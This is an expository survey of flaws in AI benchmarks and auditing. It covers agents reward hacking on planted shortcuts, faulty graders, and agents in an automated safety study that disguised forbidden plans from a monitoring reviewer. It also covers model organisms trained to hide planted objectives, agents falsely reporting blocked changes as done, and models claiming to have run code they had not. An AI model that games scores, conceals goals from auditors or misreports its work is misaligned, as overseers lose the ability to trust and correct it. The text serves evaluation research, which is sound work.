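|---|---|---|---|
| Answer source | A published solution | 303 | 0.447 |
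| Hidden state | Test files or settings within reach | 36 | None calculated |
| Generation mechanism | A regularity in how tasks are made | 7 | 0.621 |
| Interaction feedback | Scores that reveal hidden answers | 0 | 0.835 |
| Evaluation pipeline | A fault in the scoring program | 6 | 0.859 and 1.00 |

Only 2% of the misleading runs involved a regularity in the generator. Most were cases of contamination in Frontier Science, a set of research questions from OpenAI, where agents found the source paper and copied its solution.

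The authors argue that a fault's frequency and severity are separate matters. Copied answers are frequent and comparatively easy to spot. Faults in generators and scoring programs are rarer, but they can account for nearly the whole score while the submitted work looks normal. The table supports this distinction but has too little data to rank the sources by severity, because each gap comes from one case or subset, and some gaps compare different submissions. The gap of 0.447, for example, is the difference between runs that closely matched the source paper and the rest, but a correct independent derivation would also resemble that paper.

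The largest gap arose without any search by the agent. In a WildClawBench task, an agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the requested summary. The grading program marked the empty submission as invalid but still gave it full credit. As with the do-nothing agent on τ-bench, a tester can find this fault by submitting nothing. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) includes such a check and confirms that, in all 3,678 task variants, the task requirements remain unmet if the agent takes no action.

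The benchmark-wide rates call for more caution than the individual cases. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, the judge found 29 of 38 copied solutions, a recall of 0.76. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine derivations, so 29 of its 31 positive verdicts were right, a precision of 0.94. If only a tenth of the runs had been copies, the same error rates would have made about two thirds of its positive verdicts wrong. The judge matched all 21 human labels on an MLS-Bench sample, so its accuracy seems to vary between benchmarks.

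For five of the benchmarks, the researchers audited only runs they had selected as suspicious, so those rates don't apply to the benchmark as a whole. For AutoLab, a suite of 36 research and engineering tasks, the paper reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 24, but this count includes tasks that agents solved honestly, such as the database task. So 24 is the number of tasks that had a loophole, which is higher than the number in which an agent used one.

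### BaitBench: shortcuts planted on purpose

Testers need tasks with a known shortcut to measure how often agents take one. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) generates three kinds of prediction task with 50 numerical features. The agent edits a program to get the best score on a public test set. The researchers then score the program on held-out data with the shortcut removed.

| Task | Shortcut in the public test | Held-out data | Runs judged as reward hacking |
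|---|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | The same entities, such as users, appear in the training data | New entities | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicates | Each test row has near-copies with the same target in the training data | No copies | 72.5% |
| No signal | Labels are coin flips, so only fitting the public labels helps | New coin flips | 16.3% |

In the first task, a learnable signal makes up about 40% of the target's variance, a fixed offset for each entity another 40%, and noise the remaining 20%. A model that learns the signal perfectly has a typical error of √0.6, or 0.77, standard deviations of the target on both test sets. Averaging an entity's four training rows captures the offset as well as the signal and lowers the error on the public test set to √(0.2 + 0.2/4), or 0.5. For a new entity, which has no training rows, a program that falls back on the overall mean has an error of 1.0.

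Seven agents each faced 180 combinations of task, dataset size, prompt and random dataset. On average, two judging models classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, meaning the agent raised the score in a way that did not carry over to the real goal. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but more than half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments.

In half of the runs, the prompt said that gains from leakage, duplicates or entity overlap did not count. This lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. The rates for four of the other agents did not change significantly.

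The overall figure includes both deliberate exploitation and ordinary optimisation, because the judges were instructed to count both. A nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar training rows, exploits near-duplicates automatically, and an agent told only to minimise the error has good reason to keep it. In some applications, using a returning customer's history would even be good modelling. The runs with the explicit rule and the agents' notes are therefore stronger evidence that agents knowingly take shortcuts. In 404 of the 681 runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, the agent's notes identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid.

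On the two regression tasks, runs judged to be reward hacking had a median gap of 1.005 between public and held-out error, against 0.012 for the others. The judges saw these results before deciding, so the difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. The gap is easy to interpret here only because the researchers know what they removed. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, warns that hidden cases may also be harder or scored differently. On one of its building-design tasks, the agents' gap was 0.107 larger than that of the best-known designs, and about half of this excess was related to building size. On five of the seven tasks where development scores were the worst guide to hidden scores, the agent's main failure was not testing its work on cases like the hidden ones.

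Prasad and colleagues tested three easy and rewarding shortcuts, which agents may take more often than the shortcuts they meet in real work. The result therefore can't establish a lower bound on how often agents pursue such strategies when they can, although the researchers call it one. In preliminary runs on an existing language-model training task, none of the five agents tested cheated, even under pressure to produce strong results.

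### Automated research on safety methods

Agents can also search for ways to make other models safer, and a shortcut could then be mistaken for a safety improvement. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) studied ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results.

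The danger is a method that teaches the model to pass these benchmarks while it misbehaves elsewhere. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions, and they had to submit a trained model, so they couldn't write the answers themselves. For each benchmark *b*, the evaluator measured how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b)=\frac{\mathrm{score}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b}{1-\mathrm{baseline}_b}.$$

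The agents maximised the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that specialised in one benchmark would score poorly. Even a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third has a geometric mean of 34%, compared with an ordinary average of 62%.

Agents could still exploit a regularity common to all the scored benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per misbehaviour hidden. For all ten misbehaviours, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Some hidden benchmarks were more independent of the visible ones than others. The one for hallucination used a different dataset, while the one for power seeking used other games from the same collection, which may have the same quirks as the visible games. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise.

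The researchers also used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to examine further, so the chosen methods' scores on it could be slightly inflated by chance. Their final test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test over several turns, and judges its behaviour. They did not use Petri's results to select anything in these experiments. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every misbehaviour and conversation length. This is good evidence that the methods did not just fit the benchmark format, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the scenarios and judged the behaviour.

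Harm to other abilities was harder to rule out. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following, but its samples were small, so a drop had to reach about 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Every reported method passed, even though instruction following fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun an existing method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent had imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

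The 2.4% rate is not comparable with the 57.1% on BaitBench, where agents could see the shortcuts in the data and unintentional use also counted. In the safety study, a monitor had to approve the code before training, and the agents could not access the test data. The rate also includes only the cases the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

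In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri scores as the target. The best version reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri could no longer serve as the independent test, because the search had selected for high Petri scores. Measuring how much of the improvement carries over beyond Petri would require a different audit.

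## Do behaviours planted in language models make auditing methods look better than they are?

Any audit that replaced Petri would also need to be tested. When an audit finds nothing wrong with a model, the result doesn't show whether there was nothing to find or the audit missed it. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models they have planted a behaviour in, and count how often each method finds it.

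Here the training procedure is the generator, each model organism is an instance, and the planted behaviour is the stored answer. The benchmark is meant to test whether a method can find harmful behaviour that nobody planted, such as deception that develops during ordinary training. If planting leaves traces that ordinary training would not, a method can score well by detecting those traces, as sorting by variance did in causal discovery.

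### How researchers plant a behaviour

Most researchers start from a finished chat model and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. To make it favour Italian food, for example, they can write conversations in which the assistant suggests risotto and train the model to imitate them. They can also train it on synthetic documents, such as news articles reporting that the assistant tends to recommend Italian dishes. Or they can write preference pairs, each with one prompt and two answers, and use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to raise the probability of the Italian answer relative to the other.

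In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on documents that treat them as true. One such fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A language model wrote 40,000 documents for each fact. The researchers put a marker at the start of each document and added 40,000 ordinary web pages to the training data. Without these steps, the model mentioned the planted fact too often when answering unrelated questions, so an auditor could have found it by chatting about something else.

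Slocum and colleagues also tested how robust the planted facts were. Models applied plausible ones in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and stuck to them in a debate with a second model that argued against them. Facts that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model's internal states for such claims also differed from those for true statements. A method that detects this difference would find outlandish planted facts, but finding them wouldn't show that the method could find a false belief the model had picked up in ordinary training.

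### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted the general objective of doing whatever *reward models* rate highly, even where this is bad for users. Reward models are programs that imitate human judgements, and developers often use them to score a language model's responses during training.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. Afterwards it exploited the other five more often than before, as well as new errors that it met only in a prompt. It had never been rewarded for exploiting those, which is good evidence that it had learned a general objective. The researchers also trained it to hide the objective when questioned.

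Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three had the model and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

The successful teams solved the task by finding the few training documents that discuss the errors. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool whose quality metrics proved unreliable on artificial features. But Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search, which compares documents by meaning, could have replicated that team's solution. This search serves as a shortcut baseline. It shows that the documents revealed the answer, so the team's success is weak evidence that auditors need sparse autoencoders.

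Searching the training data is a fair way to audit a model, because developers who audit their own models have that data too. But an objective that develops from many small influences in the data may not appear in any single document, so the search could miss a real problem. Marks and colleagues accept that their game may have been unrealistically easy for the teams with data. They also caution against ranking techniques on the results of only four teams, which differed in size and background.

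### AuditBench and its four kinds of organism

Human auditors can't repeat a test on the same planted behaviour, because they know the answer after the first round. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on synthetic documents.

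These models often disclosed their behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues added concealment training. They collected conversations in which a model disclosed its behaviour, then used a language model to rewrite the responses without the disclosure. They trained some models only to imitate the rewritten conversations. They trained others with KTO, a method that also used the original disclosures as examples of what to avoid, and these models disclosed less. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of concealing it, which gave four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in total.

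The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the organism and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent could sometimes succeed by luck, because a list of ten common faults written without any investigation would probably include flattery.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. With this tool, a second model writes many openings of plain text, outside the chat format, for the organism to continue. Most of the gain came from organisms trained on documents, where the tool reached 86.6% with the weaker concealment and 82.6% with KTO. Continuing plain text resembles the way these organisms learned their behaviour, so the tool may partly have led them to reproduce their training documents.

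One organism reproduced its training data almost openly when Sheshadri and colleagues used a tool that makes it write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. This organism, which praised Anthropic's researchers, produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, both with the weaker concealment. With chat alone, the agent rarely found it. A model that had learned such favouritism from a small part of a huge and varied dataset would probably produce such messages less often.

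The usefulness of tools that examine a model's internals also depended on how the organism was made. On document-trained organisms with the weaker concealment, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On KTO-trained organisms, the agent did 3 to 4 points worse with them than with chat alone. One reason is that a noisy tool can distract the agent from questions it would otherwise have asked.

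Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of organism (documents, weaker concealment) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations, KTO). A developer who tested tools only on the easiest kind would greatly overestimate how well they work on the other kinds. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many kinds, because nobody knows which is most similar to future models whose problems weren't planted.

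### Traces of the training topic

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that planting a behaviour can leave strong traces. They examined 33 organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had trained on harmful advice, such as medical or investment advice. Another six kept a word secret in a guessing game, and one had come to prefer cats after training on sequences of numbers.

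The method compares an organism with its *base model*, the model before fine-tuning, on text that has nothing to do with the planted behaviour. It uses the models' internal states at each token, called *activations*, and has four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the organism's, and average the differences over all samples, separately for each of the five positions.
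3. Translate each average difference into words. One way to do this is the *logit lens*, which takes the model's last step, the one that turns activations into a prediction of the next token, and applies it directly to the difference.
4. *Steer* the organism by adding a multiple of the difference to its activations while it responds to unrelated requests, using the largest multiple that still gives coherent text.

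For token position *j*, with *h* for the activations and *x*<sub>*i*</sub> for the samples, the second step computes

$$\bar{\delta}_j=\frac{1}{10\,000}\sum_{i=1}^{10\,000}\big[h_j^{\text{organism}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big].$$

For an organism trained on risky financial advice, the words recovered from this average included "stocks", "options" and "investments", even though the samples had nothing to do with finance. This suggests that fine-tuning changed more than how the model responds in conversations about its topic. When the researchers steered the cat-loving organism and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

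Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent that could also question both models. The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models, and specific details over 30 times better.

The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant shift towards baking words improves the model's predictions on all of them. The shift would worsen predictions on other text, but the training data contain none, so training does not discourage it. When the researchers removed the shift, the organisms predicted their own training data less well and unrelated data better, as this explanation implies. The explanation fits the organism trained on numbers less well, because its training text never mentioned cats, yet the trace revealed the planted preference for them.

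The signal is artificially strong because the training used to plant a behaviour is so uniform. Ordinary chat training covers many topics, so a constant shift towards any one of them would do more harm than good. A method that relies on such a shift may therefore find nothing in a model whose bad behaviour developed during broad training. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly trained model organisms may be unrealistic stand-ins for models trained more broadly.

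### The Model Organism Lottery

A fair comparison of planting methods has to hold the behaviour constant, including how often it appears. If one organism recommends Italian food in 90% of conversations about meals and another in 30%, auditors may find the behaviour more easily in the first because its training method left a stronger trace, or only because it shows the behaviour more often. AuditBench varied the training method but did not equalise how often its organisms showed their behaviour.

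Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did equalise it in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless behaviours: a set of eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They built their model organisms from two base models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with about a billion parameters each.

The researchers used seven training methods. Six involved fine-tuning on one of three kinds of data (example conversations, synthetic documents or preference pairs), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, *integrated* DPO, was meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers have published its training data, so the researchers could repeat the original DPO stage after changing part of the data to fit the behaviour. The organism learned, for example, to favour Italian food while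 learning to be a good chat assistant. Repeated runs and variations brought the total to 61 trained organisms.

Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until organisms with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. Nearly all had rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. On average, the organisms showed their behaviour in 0.14% of unrelated responses. Ordinary responses from the OLMo submarine organisms trained on documents revealed the planted behaviour, so the researchers left these organisms out of the main results.

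They also made 96 *distilled* organisms by training fresh student models to imitate responses from a teacher in the other model family. The teacher was either an organism or a model with special instructions. The researchers matched the students' behaviour rates as well, and excluded one student whose output was incoherent.

One of the four auditing methods tested was the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. In the main tests, the oracle received the difference in activations between an organism and its base model on prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour. Another model, which did not know the behaviour, then tried to identify it from the oracle's descriptions. The table shows how often it succeeded.

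| Organisms | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Trained organisms, average | 41.1% |
| Trained by integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Distilled from trained organisms, average | 16.3% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from teachers trained by ordinary DPO | 6.0% |
| Distilled from teachers trained by integrated DPO | 4.8% |

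The distilled organisms showed their behaviour about as often as the trained ones, so the oracles' lower success on them must come mainly from how they learned it. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the original fine-tuning text leaves a recognisable mark. The distilled organisms learned from their teachers' ordinary responses, which don't have that style. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

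Of the seven training methods, integrated DPO produced the hardest or second-hardest organisms to audit with both activation oracles and steering, whichever behaviour the researchers planted. The rest of the ranking was not reliable, and the organisms that were easiest to audit changed with the planted behaviour, the base model and the auditing tool. When the researchers replaced the data for the submarine behaviour with text from a language model, the new organisms showed the behaviour as often as the old ones, but it was generally harder for the auditing methods to find.

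Chance in training explains little of this variation, at least for the cake behaviour. Retraining those organisms with the data in a different order changed the results much less than changing the training method did. However, the auditing methods rarely found the cake behaviour, so the results had less room to vary.

Access to the base model mattered more. For the Italian food behaviour, oracles that saw only the organism's activations did about equally well on every training method, while those that saw the difference from the base model did much better on some methods than on others. An auditor may not have a suitable earlier version of a finished model to compare it with, and the researchers warn that their tools often performed poorly without one.

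The exact percentages may not carry over to larger models or harmful behaviours. Models with a billion parameters are probably too small for sophisticated deception, and training a model to favour Italian food creates no incentive to conceal it. Integrated DPO also changes only one stage of training, while a real problem could begin earlier. If Szablewski and colleagues are right in predicting that behaviours planted earlier are harder to detect, even their most realistic model organisms are too easy to audit.

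### Does adding unrelated data remove the trace?

If uniform training data cause the trace, adding other data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary text removed most of the trace. Szablewski and colleagues found that one unrelated example for every ten about the behaviour was enough to reliably weaken the trace.

Szablewski and colleagues mixed the data used to plant a behaviour with an equal amount of unrelated data and found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo model organisms, the unrelated data made the behaviour substantially harder to identify in two, substantially easier in two, and made no substantial difference in the other four.

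Differences in tools may explain part of the disagreement. Logit-lens results, which are closer to Minder and colleagues' method, tended to be lower for organisms trained on mixed data wherever there was a readable signal. Matching how often the models showed the planted behaviour may explain more. Minder and colleagues warn that unrelated data can stop a model from fully learning the behaviour, so the trace may be weaker partly because the behaviour is weaker. Szablewski and colleagues tuned the training to prevent this. They later found that much of their unrelated chat data was duplicated, which may have made it less effective.

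In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted demographic biases in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Mixing unrelated chat data into the training made the organisms' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the base model's in all six comparisons. With one of the chat datasets, 11.1% of the organisms' responses used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model. The organisms' activations showed almost no trace of the bias even without the chat data, so mixing introduced a new regularity without removing an old one.

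### Weak and damaged organisms

Faults in an organism can also make auditing methods look worse than they are. The simplest fault is that the organism doesn't show its planted behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* before testing their own auditing method on AuditBench's organisms. They screened 13 organisms based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the Llama model used for AuditBench's main results.

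To pass, an organism had to meet two criteria set in advance. It had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts chosen to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed that of the unmodified Qwen model by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Seven of the 13 organisms passed. Those that failed included the organisms for flattery, deference to users, self-promotion and loyalty to Russia.

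An organism can fail this check and still have the planted behaviour. A subtle political slant might be real even if it appears in only a third of responses, and if the unmodified model already flatters its users, training has little room to add more flattery. But a miss on such an organism is weak evidence about the auditor's ability. If six of 13 organisms lacked the planted behaviour, an auditor that never missed a real behaviour would still succeed on only 54% of the 13. This calculation doesn't apply directly to AuditBench's published success rates, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that all of their Llama organisms showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

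An organism can also show the planted behaviour but have lost other abilities. Wang and colleagues compared two cake organisms from the Lottery collection that both showed the planted behaviour 71% of the time. Given an ordinary chat request, one answered normally and the other repeated itself. The logit lens turned up words about the behaviour more often in the organism that answered normally. Across 19 Lottery organisms, success with the logit lens correlated with scores on a general knowledge test (0.76) and with chat quality (0.61).

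It therefore seems that realistic organisms are not always harder to audit. Integrated DPO and distillation aim at realism and mostly gave organisms that are hard to read, but among the 19 that Wang and colleagues examined, those closest to the base model were easier to read with one tool. The results for their medical organisms were mixed. Among those with a racial bias, the more accurate organisms revealed more about the bias, but among those with a gender bias, the organisms with better chat quality revealed less. All these results are correlations, and the training methods also differed in other ways.

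Wang and colleagues propose judging an organism by three criteria. It should show the planted behaviour when triggered, keep the base model's general abilities, and produce text and activations that look natural. They recommend DPO over imitation, and advise against adding chat data unless there is a separate reason for it. They also suggest moving the organism's weights part of the way back to those of the base model:

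$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{base}}+q\,W_{\text{organism}}.$$

The model is the original organism at *q* = 1 and the base model at *q* = 0. In one organism with an age bias, the bias was as frequent at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1, but at 0.6 and below it was too rare to meet the researchers' threshold. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the written reasoning recovered as *q* fell.

The test for natural activations needs careful use because it is based on Minder and colleagues' method. If designers keep only organisms in which that method finds nothing, the selection will make the method fail on the whole collection, and the failure won't show how well it works elsewhere. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that designers could optimise an organism for these criteria without making it more realistic.

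*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model organism built to withhold knowledge should still have that knowledge, withhold only what its overseer couldn't find independently, and keep withholding it under pressure.

### When can anyone count a miss?

Despite these faults, planting a behaviour lets researchers calculate how often an auditor fails, because they know what it should have found. Marks and colleagues argue that judging auditors accurately requires a model with a known objective. In an ordinary model, an auditor can confirm some of the problems it finds, but nobody has a complete list of those it missed.

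Model organisms are still worth using, provided that someone has checked that they show the planted behaviour, because a method that misses a frequent, well-established behaviour with a strong trace has failed an easy test. Success on the same organism is weaker evidence, because the method may have succeeded mainly because the trace was strong. If the method used the base model or the training data, its success also doesn't show that it would work without them.

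The difference matters when developers use a clean audit as evidence that a model is safe. Suppose one in ten models has a hidden behaviour and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 41.1% of hidden behaviours, as the activation oracles did on trained organisms, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to 6.1%. If it detects 16.3%, as they did on distilled organisms, the probability falls only to 8.5%. Both rates may be wrong for a real model, but an auditor who assumed the higher one would trust a clean result too much.

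Researchers can also test whether an auditing method misses an unplanted behaviour, once someone has found that behaviour by another method. Kane and colleagues did this with two open models. Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not.

The method fine-tunes a small fraction of a model's weights on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should start showing it after less training than one that doesn't. The first test used organisms that misbehaved only when the prompt said that nobody was reviewing the responses, a crude version of a model that recognises when it is being tested. Limited fine-tuning distinguished these organisms from harmless controls, which ten other ways of drawing out the behaviour had failed to do.

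On the open Qwen model, training 5% of the adjustable weights produced false claims about running code at 64% of the level that full fine-tuning reached. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model. The method therefore detected a behaviour that nobody had planted. But the auditor must already suspect a behaviour to write the examples, and Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

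Unplanted behaviours carry no traces of planting, but using them as tests introduces a selection effect. Someone must discover a behaviour before it can serve as a test, so a collection of unplanted behaviours will contain mostly ones that existing methods can already find. Planting lets researchers include behaviours that no method has yet found in an ordinary model, but it may make those behaviours easier to detect.

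## How can a generator be tested before its scores are trusted?

Researchers found most of the regularities described so far only after others had published scores that depended on them. Testers can run the same kinds of check earlier. The nine steps below are in the order a tester needs their results, because a score gap, for instance, means little if some instances have no solution.

### 1. State the capability and list what the generator fixes

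The tester first writes down what a high score should demonstrate, in enough detail to decide whether a given method is a shortcut. For the mazes with every exit in the east wall, "finds a route through an unfamiliar maze" is detailed enough, because a program that just heads east doesn't do that. The tester then lists everything the generator holds constant or draws from a narrow range, such as maze size, exit position and wall density. In the later steps, the tester examines any entry that could help someone guess the answer.

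A tester making such a list would have caught the centred optima and the causal task whose columns were in causal order. The tester could easily have missed the variance pattern in causal discovery, because it arises from the weights and the noise together and no line of the code sorts variables by variance. If a language model writes the tasks, the tester can list only what the prompt specifies.

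The tester should also write the scoring rules in the same document before seeing any results. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, gave 19 models 41 office tasks in a simulated company, where a program recorded and blocked every change the agents attempted. Agents often told a customer that a blocked change had gone through, but some sent this message in the same turn as the change, before they could know it had failed. Sadon and colleagues decided how to score such cases only after a first version of the results. Their rulings at that stage turned 33 runs of nine models into violations and raised the violation rate of Claude Opus 5.5, one of the four best models, from 17% to 22%. They applied the rulings to every model, but a reader can't tell whether they would have made the same ones without seeing the results.

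### 2. Run shortcut baselines

The simplest baseline is random guessing. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a benchmark of 13 generated puzzle types about topology, the spatial relations that survive bending and stretching, such as whether a rope is knotted. Random answers scored 3.7% on three-dimensional mazes but 20% on a task about which parts of a piece of furniture form a separable unit. Llama 4 Maverick scored 24% on the furniture task, which is within the margin of error of guessing (about 4.5 points for 300 instances). Random answers averaged 7.9% over the eight reasoning tasks, and seven of the 13 models scored lower, so we can learn little about those seven models' grasp of topology from the differences between their scores.

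A second kind of baseline is given only part of the input. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), a survey of benchmark flaws, describes tests in which a model must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. Models could partly solve these tests without the first sentence, by relying on word patterns or sentence length. The equivalent for picture puzzles is to ask the question without the picture, one of the controls that Ge and colleagues use.

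A tester needs to repeat the do-nothing baseline whenever they change the instances. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* adds everyday hazards to tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps. One example is an email in which a friend suggests a different password from the one the user chose. An added record could accidentally fulfil part of the task, so the researchers ran this check on the original scenarios and again on every finished variant. They removed one scenario because it failed the check in every instance.

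The tester can measure how well each remaining suspected feature on the list predicts the answer by itself, as the sort-and-regress baseline did for variance. Each baseline tests only the regularity it uses. Even if it scores well, the methods under test may be solving the task as intended, and only an intervention (step 5) can show whether they depend on the same regularity.

### 3. Check that instances are solvable and have one answer

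An independent solver should attempt every instance, or at least a large sample. This would have exposed the impossible River Crossing puzzles. The solver should share as little code as possible with the generator, because a shared bug would make both wrong in the same way. If the SynLogic generator that evaluates repeated powers from left to right had been checked with its own arithmetic, every wrong answer would have passed. For small instances, the solver can try every possible answer and count the correct ones. If several are correct, the tester must either discard the instance or have the scoring rule accept them all.

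Ge and colleagues build such checks into their generators, which reject unsolvable and ambiguous scenes. When a task depends on marks or parts in the picture, the generators also check that these are visible. A puzzle with a single answer in the generator's data can still be ambiguous in the picture if one object hides another.

Testers should look for duplicates at the same stage. *MindTopo* has a main set of 3,900 instances and an extended set of 11,035, but 2,250 of the extended instances give a model exactly the same input as an instance in the main set. Ge and colleagues excluded these and five further repeats from their extended evaluation.

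Filtering can introduce new regularities. If a solver has a time limit and the tester discards whatever it can't solve, the remaining instances are the easy ones, so the tester needs to rerun the baselines after filtering. A solver also won't detect a shortcut in a well-formed task. For example, every centred function in the optimisation benchmarks was solvable.

### 4. Add null instances and matched twins

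A null instance has nothing planted in it, so anything a method finds there is a false alarm. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) used null instances to test methods for auditing bias. Language models answered questionnaire items about 10,000 invented Indian people, each described by six attributes such as gender, religion and caste. The auditor checks whether a model treats people with a combination of attributes differently from what the separate attributes predict.

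A common criterion flags a combination of attributes if its answers lie further from a reference point than the answers for either attribute alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points above the reference point on anxiety and Muslims 4 points above it on depression. The criterion flags Muslim women even if these two effects only add up, because their ratings are then √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference point.

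To make null data, Rahul and colleagues split each person's answers into the overall average, the effects of the six attributes and a leftover. They gave each leftover a random sign and added the parts back together, which keeps the effects of single attributes but cancels any effect specific to a combination. In 150 such datasets, each with 738 combinations, the common criterion produced an average of 66.1 false alarms and at least one in every dataset. Their own method, which measures the distance from the sum of the separate effects, produced an average of 0.09.

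The common criterion did so badly partly because its usual significance test uses the wrong null. The test shuffles identities among people, which removes the effects of single attributes as well as those of combinations. Any real effect of gender or religion alone then looks like an effect of combinations. A null instance should remove only the effect being tested, which here means keeping the effects of single attributes.

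A method that never flags anything would pass this check, so testers also need instances with planted effects. When Rahul and colleagues planted combination effects of known size, their method found 84% of them, while the common criterion found 32%, even with the significance test repaired.

Null data can contain effects that nobody planted. Real questionnaire answers are whole numbers, so Rahul and colleagues also rounded some of their null data. Suppose that a person's score is 3.3 and that each of two attributes raises it by 0.15. With one attribute, the score is 3.45 and the rounded answer stays at 3. With both, the score is 3.6 and the answer becomes 4. Rounding has created a combination effect. Their method aims for a false alarm in at most 5% of datasets. For the rounded data, they report a rate of 40% when every flag counts as false, as their registered plan specified, and 20% when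 they exclude flags where rounding alone created an effect large enough to detect.

Safety tests need a matched twin, an instance that looks the same but in which the suspect action is appropriate. In one of Sadon and colleagues' tasks, a customer claims in a comment on a support ticket that the company has approved a 20% credit. The linked staff record shows that it hasn't, so an agent that confirms the credit has acted on a false claim. In the twin, the staff did approve the credit, and an agent that refuses to confirm it fails. Only four models failed a twin by refusing, in a total of seven runs.

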